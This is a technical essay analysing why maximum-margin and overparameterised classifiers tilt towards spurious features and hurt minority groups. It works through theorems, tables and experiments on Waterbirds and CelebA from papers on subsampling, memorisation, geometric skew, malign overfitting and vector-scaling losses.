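Even if the bound is loose, a group's reach in high dimensions can vary greatly with direction. Suppose a group has 3,498 standard Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions, matching the number of landbirds on land in Waterbirds. Its reach is about 3.4 along a direction chosen in advance, but about 45, the typical length of such a vector, along the direction of any one of its own points. The group therefore does not reach equally far in every direction, as a disc would. The SVM chooses its direction after seeing the points, so the smaller figure may not apply. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their theory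 as most applicable in low to moderate dimensions.

### How the gap depends on the tail

Whether larger groups reach further by enough to matter depends on the noise and on how the minority grows with the majority. In the table, "gap" means the typical reach of p points minus that of m points. The numerical column uses p = 10,000 and m = 100. The uniform and Gaussian noise have standard deviation 1 along each axis, and the exponential and Cauchy noise have scale 1.

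| Noise | Minority size | Gap for large p | Gap at 10,000 and 100 | SVM limit according to the group theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a disc | Any growing m | Tends to 0 | 0.12 | Invariant classifier |
| Gaussian | m = βp | ln(1/β)/√(2 ln p), tends to 0 | 1.39 | Invariant classifier |
| Gaussian | m = p^τ | (1 − √τ)·√(2 ln p), grows | 1.39 | Depends on ‖ψ‖ |
| Exponential tail | m = βp | ln(1/β), constant | 4.6 | Not covered |
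| Power-law tail | m = βp | Proportional to (1 − β^(1/α))·p^(1/α), grows | About 3,150 (Cauchy) | Not covered |

The first two rows assume that ‖ψ‖ does not shrink. In the third row, Theorem 6 applies if the gap exceeds 2‖ψ‖ plus fluctuations, and Theorem 7 applies if ‖ψ‖ grows faster than the gap. If the ratio of the gap to 2‖ψ‖ settles between zero and one, neither theorem applies, and the disc model predicts a constant tilt.

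Exponential noise is of the Gumbel type. Theorem 2 covers it on a line, but the group theorems don't cover it because their concentration condition fails. Pruszczyk and Schehr show that the largest of n exponential values fluctuates by an amount of order one, however large n is. With a fixed class ratio, the systematic gap also stays constant as n grows, so chance and group size have effects of similar size.

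Power-law noise violates the condition more severely. Two samples of the same size m can differ in reach by order m^(1/α), the same order as the reach itself. Subsampling would still reduce the typical gap, since m is smaller than p, but it would not make the groups symmetric.

The two Gaussian rows show that the type of tail does not alone determine whether imbalance hurts. Chaudhuri and colleagues present the Gaussian as the case where it does and the uniform distribution as the case where it is harmless, but their Theorem 7 shows that Gaussian noise also leads to the invariant classifier if the groups keep a fixed size ratio. This is the more natural limit for a growing dataset, because collecting more data from the same population normally keeps the ratio fixed.

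However, the gap falls only as 1/√(ln p), so halving it means raising p to its fourth power, for instance from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶. A single dataset can also fit both rows. For example, a majority of 10,000 with a minority of 100 fits both m = 0.01p and m = √p. As p grows, the gap shrinks to zero under the first pattern and grows without bound under the second, but in this dataset it is 1.39 either way. For a finite sample, one has to compare the actual gap with 2‖ψ‖.

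### When the direction converges but the error ratio does not

Theorem 7 concerns the direction of w, but the effect on the minority groups may not vanish even if the tilt does. Under Gaussian noise, the largest noise values keep growing with p, so the training data stay separable only if the classes also move apart, with ‖μ‖ growing at about the rate √(2 ln p). Chaudhuri and colleagues note the same requirement in their analysis of unequal classes. As ‖μ‖ grows, the boundary lies further out in each group's tail, where error rates are more sensitive to small shifts.

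Take the case m = βp, in which the SVM does converge to the invariant classifier. In the disc model, half the gap in reach comes off the minority groups' distance from the boundary:

½ × gap ≈ ln(1/β) / (2√(2 ln p))

This tends to zero. But moving a group mean closer by a small distance t multiplies the group's error by about exp(‖μ‖·t). Since ‖μ‖ ≈ √(2 ln p), the two square roots cancel, leaving a factor of exp(½·ln(1/β)) = √(p/m), the same as for unequal classes on a line. If ‖ψ‖ stays fixed, the small loss of core weight contributes another constant factor of exp(ln²(1/β)/(8‖ψ‖²)).

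The next table shows the disc formula's results for a size ratio of 100 to 1, a spurious offset of 3, and ‖μ‖ equal to the majority's typical reach. These values make the invariant classifier's error exactly 1/p.

| Majority size p | Minority size m | SVM tilt | SVM worst-group error, as a multiple of the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10² | 13.4° | 17 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 8.2° | 15 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 5.5° | 14 |

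The angle between the two classifiers goes to zero, but the maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error goes to about 13 times that of the best classifier. This multiple is higher if the classes are further apart than separability requires.

How much this matters depends on whether one cares about relative or absolute error. Both error rates go to zero as p grows, and in the last row the SVM misclassifies only about one minority example in 700 trillion. The absolute difference between the classifiers therefore vanishes, as Theorem 7 states, but only because both become nearly perfect.

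The two classifiers agree even more cleanly when the noise is bounded, for a similar reason. If the training data stay separable no matter how many points we add, the populations do not overlap, and the invariant classifier makes no errors. The theorem is most secure where group robustness is no longer much of a problem.

### The experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA

Real networks are far from that regime, since they make many errors on their worst groups. To see whether the theory is relevant to them, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They first fine-tuned the whole network on the full, unbalanced training set for 10 passes. They then froze the features and trained a new linear layer for 100 passes, either on all the data or on a balanced subsample. Because both versions use the same features, any difference between them comes from the last layer.

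They also repeated the second stage in low dimensions, because the theory should work best there. They replaced the 2,048 features with their first four principal components, the directions along which the features vary most. These explain about 99% of the variance.

| Last layer | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, 2,048 features | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
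| Balanced data, 2,048 features | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| All data, 4 components | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Balanced data, 4 components | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy by 25 percentage points on Waterbirds and by 47 on CelebA. With four components, the gains were almost as large, at 23 and 43 points. This is good evidence that the harm does not require thousands of features and that retraining the last layer can undo most of it. On CelebA, the balanced classifier lost about four points of average accuracy.

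The results are weaker evidence that unequal reach is the cause. The theory applies to separable data, and four components may well not be enough to separate 4,795 bird images, let alone 162,770 portraits. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not report training accuracy for these classifiers. If some training points remain on the wrong side of the boundary, the number of examples in each group directly affects the average loss, and balancing would help regardless of the tails. They also trained the last layer with Adam, which converged to a different direction from the SVM in Soudry and colleagues' experiment.

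Chaudhuri and colleagues examined the tails by plotting histograms of each group along the four principal components. They describe the groups as long-tailed because they do not look uniform, and conclude that the mechanism in their theorems "might contribute" to the success of subsampling. Their caution is suitable, because almost any natural distribution would pass this test, including Gaussian noise, and under Theorem 7, Gaussian groups can have a vanishing gap. A more direct test would measure how far each group's most extreme training points lie from its mean and compare the differences with the spurious offset.

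The group sizes alone allow a rough version of that test. If the noise were Gaussian with the same spread in every group, the larger landbird group in Waterbirds would reach about 0.9 standard deviations further than the smaller one, and the larger waterbird group about 1.0 further. In CelebA the gap would be 0.7 for blond people. It would be 0.02 for non-blond people, because the numbers of non-blond men and women are almost equal. Balancing the data helped almost twice as much on CelebA as on Waterbirds, although the smaller gaps would seem to imply a smaller effect.

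This suggests that differences in reach are at most part of the reason the last layer does poorly on its worst group. It does not refute the theory, because the spurious offset could be weaker relative to the noise in one dataset than in the other, the noise may not be Gaussian, and CelebA's unequal classes also shift the intercept.

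## The case that fitting every training point harms minority groups

In the disc model, most training points have no effect on the boundary because they lie inside the hull of their own class. This stops being true when features far outnumber training examples. Each example then has noise that no other example shares. A linear classifier can use that noise to fit the example individually, and almost every example can become a support vector. The number of examples in a group then affects the boundary directly, not only through how far the most extreme ones reach.

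### What it costs to memorise an example

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analysed a model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N features that contain only noise:

core feature ~ Normal(y, σ_core²)

spurious feature ~ Normal(a, σ_spu²)

each noise feature ~ Normal(0, σ_noise²/N)

The training set has n examples, of which n_maj have a = y and n_min have a = −y. Dividing the noise variance by N keeps the length of an example's noise vector close to σ_noise, however many noise features there are. When N is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w therefore changes that example's score but hardly affects the scores of other examples, in the training set or outside it. Sagawa and colleagues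 call this memorising the example.

The maximum-margin classifier, or SVM, is the shortest w that gives every training point a score of at least 1. Memorising an example makes w longer, because raising its score by s means adding s/σ_noise² times its noise vector to w, which adds s²/σ_noise² to ‖w‖².

Suppose the spurious feature has no noise at all, and consider a classifier that ignores the core feature and gives the spurious feature a weight of 1. Every majority example scores exactly 1 and needs no memorising. Every minority example scores −1 and has to gain 2, so the total is

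‖w‖² ≈ 1 + 4·n_min/σ_noise²

Now consider a classifier that ignores the spurious feature. If σ_core = 1, the core feature alone gets 16% of every group wrong, and many other examples score below 1. With the best choice of core weight, the average cost is about 0.46/σ_noise² per example, so

‖w‖² ≈ constant + 0.46·n/σ_noise²

To fit every training point, the spurious classifier needs a norm that grows with the size of the minority, while the classifier that uses the core feature needs one that grows with the size of the whole training set. With these noise levels, the spurious classifier has the smaller norm if the minority makes up less than about 12% of the data. Sagawa and colleagues prove the same two growth rates with unspecified constants and extend the argument to classifiers that use both features.

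Their Theorem 1 gives the consequence for the worst group. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 if N is large enough and

- the majority makes up at least 2,000/2,001 of the data, and n_min ≥ 100;
- σ_core² ≥ 1 and σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16·ln(100·n_maj));
- σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600².

Without the noise features, a classifier trained with group weights does much better. For a majority share of 2,000/2,001, σ_core = 1 and σ_spu = 0, the theorem guarantees a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of large samples. Weighting the groups equally removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. By symmetry, the best weight on the spurious feature is then zero, and the error is 15.9% in every group. The same group weights cannot help once the noise features make the data separable, because fixed weights do not change the maximum-margin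 limit.

The theorem's conditions are severe. They imply a training set of at least 200,100 examples and an imbalance of 2,000 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 in Waterbirds. The effect itself needs much less. Let the number of noise features go to infinity, keep σ_spu = 0, and let n be large compared with σ_noise². Write c and s for the weights on the core and spurious features. The SVM then minimises the average squared shortfall

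average over training examples of max(0, 1 − c·y·x_core − s·y·a)²

and its error on a minority group is Φ(s/c − 1). Solving this numerically for σ_core = 1 gives:

| Minority share of the training data | s/c | Worst-group error of the SVM | Worst-group error of the invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.56 | 33% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 58% | 16% |
| 5% | 1.80 | 79% | 16% |

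The SVM's error exceeds 2/3 when the minority share falls to about 7.5%, which is 150 times the share that the theorem allows. In the first row, the SVM and the invariant classifier agree even though every kind of memorising is possible. With equal groups, the average shortfall is convex and has the same value at s and −s, so its minimum is at s = 0.

The hard-margin SVM on all N + 2 features behaves like a soft-margin classifier on the two informative ones, which allows examples to fall short of the margin but penalizes the shortfalls. Even an ordinary majority example that scores 0.8 on the core feature adds to the penalty, and there are many such examples. At the solution, the many small shortfalls in the majority add up to as much as the fewer, larger ones in the minority. The tails of the noise are therefore not the cause here, unlike in the disc model.

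### The experiments of 2020

Sagawa and colleagues first trained models of increasing size on real images from CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the groups so that each had the same total influence on the loss. For CelebA, they widened a ten-layer network. For Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network, and raised the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

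| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training point | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so choosing by the average alone would have favoured the large models. In those models, test error was highest for the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. Even the large models were small by the standards of the time, and the results are best read as evidence about the mechanism. With the noise levels used above, the idealised calculation gives an error of 79% at roughly the minority share of Waterbirds, which overstates the harm.

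Sagawa and colleagues ran a cleaner test on synthetic data, with 3,000 training examples, 90% of them from the majority groups. Each example had 100 core features with noise variance 100 and 100 spurious features with noise variance 1. The best possible combination of the core features would misclassify 15.9% of each group. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. A large model performed best when the spurious features were replaced with noise centred on zero, or when they were kept but the groups were made equal in size. Large models also did no worse than small ones when the spurious features were noisier than the core ones.

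Subsampling the real datasets gave a similar result. On CelebA it left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points below the best small network trained on everything. Its average error was also lower, at 11.1% against 11.3%. So fitting every training point was harmful when most of the points came from the majority, but not in itself.

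### When the core feature is fully predictive

In the memorisation model, the core feature is too noisy to determine the label, and the spurious feature supplies information that the core feature lacks. The model describes bird photographs poorly, because the bird's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers still rely on the background when the core feature is sufficient.

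They restricted themselves to tasks that ought to be easy. The core features determine the label completely and have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B, and is independent of the core features given the label. The classifier receives the two kinds of feature separately, not mixed. The simplest such task has one core feature equal to the label y, so the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle. The maximum-margin classifier for this task ignores the spurious feature, however unequal in size the four groups are.

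Real core features, however, vary within a class. Nagarajan and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, then computed the shortest weight vector that gave every image a score of at least 1. The vector's length grew with the number of training images. They found the same growth on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects.

A minority group is therefore cheaper to fit than the whole dataset. Let w_all be the shortest vector that uses only core features and gives every training point a score of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest that does so for the minority points alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the two lengths a geometric skew. Writing κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and setting B = 1, they bound the SVM's weight on the spurious feature by

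1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1

The lower bound comes from comparing two ways to fit the data. The first uses only the core features and has length ‖w_all‖. The second gives the spurious feature a weight of 1, which gives majority points a margin of 1 as long as the core features do not reduce it. The spurious feature gives minority points a margin of −1, so the core features must add 2 there, which takes a length of 2‖w_min‖. This second classifier has length √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the SVM can be no longer than that.

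If the SVM's spurious weight is below 1, its core features still have to give every point a score of at least 1 − w_sp, which takes a length of at least (1 − w_sp)·‖w_all‖. Combining the two inequalities gives

w_sp ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²)/‖w_all‖

For long vectors this is close to 1 − 2κ. The published bound has √κ in place of κ, so it is weaker than what its proof establishes. A similar comparison on the majority alone shows when the spurious weight is positive. For the upper bound, a positive spurious weight lowers the minority's margin, so the core features must contribute at least 1 + w_sp to that margin. This requires a length of at least (1 + w_sp)·‖w_min‖, which cannot exceed ‖w_all‖.

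As the minority shrinks, κ goes to zero and w_sp approaches a value of at least 1. Reversing the background of a majority image then lowers its score by about 2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −1. In their digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues raised the training correlation between label and spurious feature from none to perfect, and reversed the correlation for testing. The maximum-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. They also describe a second effect, which arises because gradient descent stops before it reaches this classifier.

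The bound does not determine when the skew is large enough to matter. The published lower bound is positive only if κ is below 1/4, and the one in the proof only if κ is below about 1/2. If the spurious feature in the earlier disc example (core offset of 6, groups of 10,000 and 100) is instead exactly +3 or −3, a classifier that uses only the core feature has a majority margin of 2.15 and a minority margin of 3.49, so κ = 2.15/3.49 ≈ 0.62. Both lower bounds are then negative, but the SVM still tilts by 12.6 degrees towards the spurious feature.

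Nagarajan and colleagues also assume that the norm grows. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but do not derive this. Chaudhuri and colleagues object instead that the lower bound comes without conditions on the data distribution that would make it positive, and they present their own analysis of the tails as filling that gap. In two dimensions the two accounts describe the same thing, because the length needed to fit a group with the core feature is 1/(core offset − reach). If the reach grows with the sample, so does the norm. κ approaches 1 if the noise is bounded and the classes are a fixed distance apart.

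When there are more features than examples, the norm grows for a different reason, namely memorisation. If the squared norm rises in proportion to the number of examples, as it does for the core-only classifier in the memorisation model, then κ is about √(n_min/n). For the group sizes in Waterbirds, κ would be 0.22. The published bound would guarantee a spurious weight of at least 0.05, while the bound in the proof would guarantee at least about 0.55. With equal groups, κ would be 0.71, and the upper bound would still allow a spurious weight of 0.41. The upper bound therefore cannot show that balancing the groups removes the spurious feature in this regime, although the symmetry of the memorisation model does.

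### Separating the data by any fixed margin

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no other way of fitting all the training data is fairer to the minority than the maximum-margin classifier.

Their data come from two environments, which could be two hospitals or two populations. In an environment with parameter θ,

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is the spurious one, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. An environment with θ = 1 corresponds to the two majority groups of the four-group model, and one with θ = −1 to the two minority groups. At θ = 0 the spurious feature is uninformative. The first environment has θ₁ = 1 and N₁ examples, the second has parameter θ₂ and N₂ examples, and N is the total. The learner knows which environment each training example came from.

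The robust error of a classifier is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1. For a linear classifier w without an intercept, the error at θ is

Φ(−(w·μ_c + θ·w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

The expression in the brackets is linear in θ, so the worst case is always at θ = 1 or θ = −1. Robust error therefore equals worst-group error in the four-group model, and it is at least 1/2 whenever w·μ_s ≥ w·μ_c.

Wald and colleagues measure the margin in units of σ√d, the typical length of a noise vector. Their Theorem 1 assumes that N₁ and N₂ both exceed 65, that the normalised margin γ is at most 1/(4√N), and that

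θ₂ > −N₁γ / √(288·N₂)

Under these assumptions there are signal strengths ‖μ_c‖ and ‖μ_s‖, a noise level σ and a dimension d larger than N for which each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
- The average of y_i·x_i over the training set separates the data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
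- Any learning rule whose classifier separates the data with normalised margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The third claim treats the directions of μ_c and μ_s as random. If they were fixed, a rule that ignored the data and always returned the correct μ_c would be a counterexample. In these settings, μ_c separates the training data with a good margin if the target error is low enough. So robust separating classifiers exist, but the training data do not contain enough information to find one.

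Once γ and the sample sizes are fixed, the theorem gives signal strengths for which separating the training data by γ makes a classifier fail. A smaller γ requires a weaker core signal relative to the spurious one, so the theorem does not imply that every classifier with zero training error fails on a given dataset.

### Why the spurious component cannot be avoided

The proof first shows that only the part of w in the span of the training examples matters. The vector w is the sum of a combination of training examples and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. Given the data, the parts of μ_c and μ_s outside that span could point in any direction in the remaining d − N dimensions. The training data contain no information about those directions, so the remainder of w is almost certainly close to perpendicular to them, and its effect on w·μ_c and w·μ_s shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

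That leaves w ≈ Σ β_i·y_i·x_i. Every y_i·x_i contains μ_c, and it also contains μ_s, multiplied by the θ of its environment. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the coefficients β_i over the two environments. Then

w·μ_c ≈ ‖μ_c‖²·(S₁ + S₂)

w·μ_s ≈ ‖μ_s‖²·(S₁ + θ₂·S₂)

We choose σ so that noise vectors have length one, and we fix w at length one too. Since the noise vectors are almost perpendicular, an example's score comes mostly from its own coefficient. A margin of γ on every example therefore requires S₁ to be at least of order N₁γ. Because w has length one, S₂ is at most of order √N₂. If ‖μ_s‖² is large enough relative to ‖μ_c‖², then w·μ_s exceeds w·μ_c and the classifier is no better than chance at θ = −1.

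Each example in the first environment contains some of the spurious direction, so a classifier that fits all of these examples with margin γ must also include some of it. The second environment could cancel this spurious part if θ₂ were negative enough, but the condition on θ₂ prevents this by keeping the possible cancellation below a fraction of N₁γ.

The constants in the proof are large. With 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second and the largest γ the theorem allows, the proof requires a spurious signal about nine times as strong as the core one. In their simulations with these sample sizes and θ₂ = 0, Wald and colleagues used a spurious signal only twice as strong as the core one. They trained linear models with ERM, group DRO and four methods that penalise differences between environments. In low dimensions, the methods designed for invariance had clearly better robust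 accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, all six methods eventually fitted the training data perfectly, and the advantage over ERM faded.

They also proved why this happens for one of these methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The IRM penalty, like the logistic loss, approaches zero as the scores on separable data grow. As the L2 penalty on the weights vanishes, the IRM solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier, as the ERM solution does.

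### A two-stage algorithm that does not fit everything

The algorithm that succeeds in the same settings is simple. It splits the examples from each environment into two halves. In the first stage, it averages y·x over one half of each environment, which gives two classifiers:

w₁ ≈ μ_c + θ₁·μ_s and w₂ ≈ μ_c + θ₂·μ_s, plus noise

In the second stage, the algorithm uses the other halves of the data to combine w₁ and w₂ into v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The coefficients v₁ and v₂ must give positive examples the same average score in both environments, which is a version of the equal opportunity fairness criterion. Among the combinations that meet this condition and have max(|v₁|, |v₂|) = 1, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total of y times the score.

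With unlimited data, the constraint amounts to v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which is the condition for cancelling μ_s. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the solution is v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1, so the algorithm discards the classifier from the first environment. If θ₂ is ½ instead, the solution is v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1. The algorithm then subtracts half of the first classifier from the second, which cancels the spurious direction but lowers the scores of the examples used to train the first. A rule that must fit those examples by a fixed margin could not do this.

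The second stage cannot overfit much because it fits only two numbers. The environments must differ, and the simplest version of Wald and colleagues' guarantee assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ are more than 0.1 apart. The algorithm also requires an environment label for each training example, which gradient descent on the pooled data does not.

On Waterbirds, they tested a variant that used logistic regression on random features and all the training data in both stages. They measured how much the false-negative rate, the share of positive examples that a classifier misses, differed between the two backgrounds. For an ordinary classifier, a penalty on this gap worked until the model had about 1,000 features and could fit every training point. Beyond that, the penalty had no effect. In the two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. A smaller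 gap need not mean a lower worst-group error, so this result supports the claim about penalties more than the use of the algorithm as a remedy for the worst group.

### Which groups the theorem covers

Wald and colleagues write that their result holds even for balanced data, which seems to conflict with the finding that balancing the groups removes the harm. The condition on θ₂ explains the difference. For environments of equal size and the largest permitted margin, N₁ = N₂ = N/2 and γ = 1/(4√N), so

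N₁γ / √(288·N₂) = (√N/8) / (12√N) = 1/96

The theorem therefore requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, and a smaller γ brings this limit closer to zero. The spurious feature has to be nearly uninformative in the second environment or agree with the label there, so it still predicts the label in the pooled data. In the four-group model, by contrast, θ₂ = −1, and the two correlations cancel when the environments are the same size. The theorem's "balanced data" have equal numbers of examples from each environment, but the spurious correlation remains.

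Reaching θ₂ = −1 at the largest margin requires N₁ to be about 4,600 times N₂. N₂ must also exceed 65, so the training set would need more than 300,000 examples. At Waterbirds' 19:1 ratio, the theorem covers θ₂ only down to about −0.06.

No refinement of the proof could extend the result to balanced groups with opposite spurious signs. The average of y_i·x_i is a counterexample. With N₁ = N₂, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, it equals

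μ_c + ½·(1 − 1)·μ_s + average noise = μ_c + average noise

If the signals are weak and the dimension is high, this classifier still separates the training data with a normalised margin of order 1/√N, by the argument Wald and colleagues use for their second claim. As the dimension grows further in their scaling, the effect of the average noise on new examples and the robust error both go to zero. The classifier can then fit every training point and be robust, and the learner doesn't need to know the directions.

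### Few dimensions and many

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of features, the maximum-margin classifier converges to the invariant one as the groups grow, if the difference in reach becomes negligible. In the negative results, the number of features can exceed the number of examples, and the maximum-margin classifier is a different kind of average in the two cases.

The contrast is sharpest when the dimension is so high that the core and spurious signals are small compared with the noise in any one example. All the noise vectors are then almost perpendicular and equally long, so every example is a support vector with nearly the same coefficient. The SVM is approximately the sum of y_i·x_i. In the four-group model with p examples in each majority group and m in each minority group, the part of the sum that does not come from noise points along

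μ + [(p − m)/(p + m)]·ψ

where μ and ψ are the core and spurious offsets. The next table compares the tilt towards the spurious feature for offsets of 6 and 3.

| | Two dimensions | Dimension far above sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Training points that fix the boundary | The few most extreme | Nearly all |
| What gives a group its influence | Its reach | Its number of examples |
| Tilt for groups of 10,000 and 100 | 12.9° | 26.1° |
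| Tilt as the groups grow in the ratio 100:1 | Tends to 0° if they stay separable | Stays at 26.1° |
| Tilt for groups of equal size | Close to 0° | Close to 0° |

The largest possible tilt in the disc model is 26.6 degrees, which is the tilt of the spurious classifier. So in high dimensions, a ratio of 100:1 tilts the SVM almost as far as the spurious classifier. Collecting more data from the same population does not help as long as the dimension stays sufficiently larger than the number of training points. It also matters little whether the noise is Gaussian or bounded, since the result does not depend on extreme values. At the 19:1 ratio of Waterbirds, the worst-group error would exceed 1/2 once the spurious offset was about 5% larger than the core offset.

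The positive and negative theorems are therefore consistent, but real networks don't meet the conditions of either. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50's last layer, no real dataset is large enough for the positive theorem's bounds on Gaussian noise. The proof by Wald and colleagues assumes that d is at least of order N². For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, that would be 23 million features, ignoring constants. CelebA, with about 80 images per feature, is further from the high-dimensional regime than Waterbirds but still far from the low-dimensional one.

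Balancing the data also helped with only four principal components. Memorising is unlikely to explain this, since four features leave little room to fit thousands of images individually. If those features cannot separate the data, group size matters for a third reason, which is that larger groups count for more in the average loss. Group weights can correct that. This fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose small models did well with group weights and whose large ones needed balanced data.

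## The case for maximising a different margin

Some researchers keep every training example but change the margin that training maximises, requiring a larger margin for minority groups than for majority groups.

The disc example shows how this can remove the tilt. With a core offset of u = 6 and reaches of R = 3.85 and r = 2.51 for the majority and minority groups, the invariant classifier has margins of u − R = 2.15 and u − r = 3.49. The SVM tilts to even these out. Suppose we instead

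minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for majority points and y(w·x) ≥ λ for minority points

If λ = (u − r)/(u − R) ≈ 1.62, the invariant classifier meets both constraints with equality. Tilting w in either direction violates one of them, and fixing that requires a longer w, so the invariant classifier is the solution. Its majority margin is 0.62 times its minority margin.

λ does not depend on the spurious offset v, so setting it does not require knowing how strong the spurious feature is. It does require the core offset, the reach of each group, and group labels for the training data. If λ is too large, the boundary tilts the other way. At λ = 2 it tilts by about five degrees, and the majority groups become the worst off. Their error is then 5.6 times the lowest possible error, compared with about 110 times for the worst-off groups under the ordinary SVM.

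### Shifting scores and scaling them

Gradient descent on the logistic loss ignores fixed weights in the limit, so it needs some other way to produce unequal margins. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare the candidates within one formula, the vector-scaling (VS) loss:

loss = ω_g · log(1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g·s))

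Here s is the example's score, and each group g has a weight ω, an additive adjustment ι and a multiplicative factor Δ. Once the score is high, the loss is approximately

exp(−(Δ_g·s − ι_g − ln ω_g))

The additive adjustment therefore acts like a weight and becomes negligible in the same way. The factor Δ_g multiplies the score s, so its effect grows with the score. In the limit, the points nearest the boundary in each group have the same value of Δ_g·s, so a group with a smaller Δ_g has a larger margin.

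Kini and colleagues make this precise for two classes in their Theorem 1. They minimise the total VS-loss over vectors w up to a given length. As the permitted length grows, the direction of the minimiser converges to that of a cost-sensitive SVM, which requires a score of at least 1 in the majority class and at least Δ_maj/Δ_min in the minority class. The values of ω and ι do not affect the limit. When the factors differ by group, the loss leads to a group-sensitive SVM, which is the optimisation problem above. The disc example would use Δ = 1 for the majority and Δ = 0.62 for the minority.

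Early in training, these factors work against the minority. When all scores are zero, an example's effect on w is proportional to ω·Δ, so a minority example with Δ = 0.62 has only 0.62 times the effect of a majority example. A positive ι for the minority can offset this. In a linear experiment by Kini and colleagues, adding this ι let training reach a low error orders of magnitude sooner but did not change the limit.

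They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes and evaluated it at the end, well after it had fitted the training data. They set Δ to (group size / largest group size)^0.3, which corresponds to a margin 3.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive adjustment only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
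| Multiplicative factor only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The pattern fits the theorem. The multiplicative factor adds about seven points on its own, while the additive adjustment adds two, which is within the variation between runs. Kini and colleagues chose the exponent 0.3 without tuning it, so a better exponent might add more. But Chaudhuri and colleagues reached 88% on the same dataset by retraining only the last layer on balanced data.

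### Unequal classes in high dimensions

If the minority is a class instead of a group within each class, a margin ratio has a much simpler effect. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, show that it leaves the direction of w unchanged and moves only the intercept, by

(λ − 1)/(λ + 1) × the ordinary SVM's margin

The ordinary boundary lies halfway across the gap between the two classes, and changing λ shifts it within that gap without rotating it. One can therefore rebalance the classes after training without optimising again. But because the boundary doesn't rotate, rebalancing classes cannot remove a tilt towards a spurious feature. Removing the tilt requires margins that differ between groups of the same class.

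Both papers calculate the error of the rebalanced SVM for Gaussian classes when the number of features d and the number of examples n grow in proportion. Let D_y be the distance of class y's mean from the boundary, on the correct side. The class's error rate then converges to Φ(−D_y). To find the distances, one chooses the direction and intercept that allow the largest margins κ_y, in the required ratio, subject to

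average over training examples of max(0, κ_y − D_y − G)² ≤ (1 − ρ²)·d/n

where G is standard normal and ρ² is the share of w's squared length that lies in the directions of the class means. The left side measures how far examples would fall short of their required margins without memorisation. The right side limits how much of this shortfall w can make up by memorising their noise. More features per example allow more memorisation. Theorem 2 of Kini and colleagues gives this result for any fixed margin ratio, provided that d/n is high enough for the data to be separable.

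In a simulation by Lyu and colleagues with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a minority of 15%, more than half of the minority's training points lay exactly on the margin. The scores of new minority examples would have spread below the margin, many of them onto the wrong side of the boundary. The majority's mean was further from the boundary, so fewer of its training points needed memorised noise to reach the margin.

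The two papers agree on the best ratio. The average of the two classes' error rates is lowest when both class means lie at the same distance D from the boundary, which also makes the two error rates equal. If the class means are μ and −μ and the minority's share of the data is π, Lyu and colleagues give the ratio as

λ = [g⁻¹(h/π) + D] / [g⁻¹(h/(1 − π)) + D]

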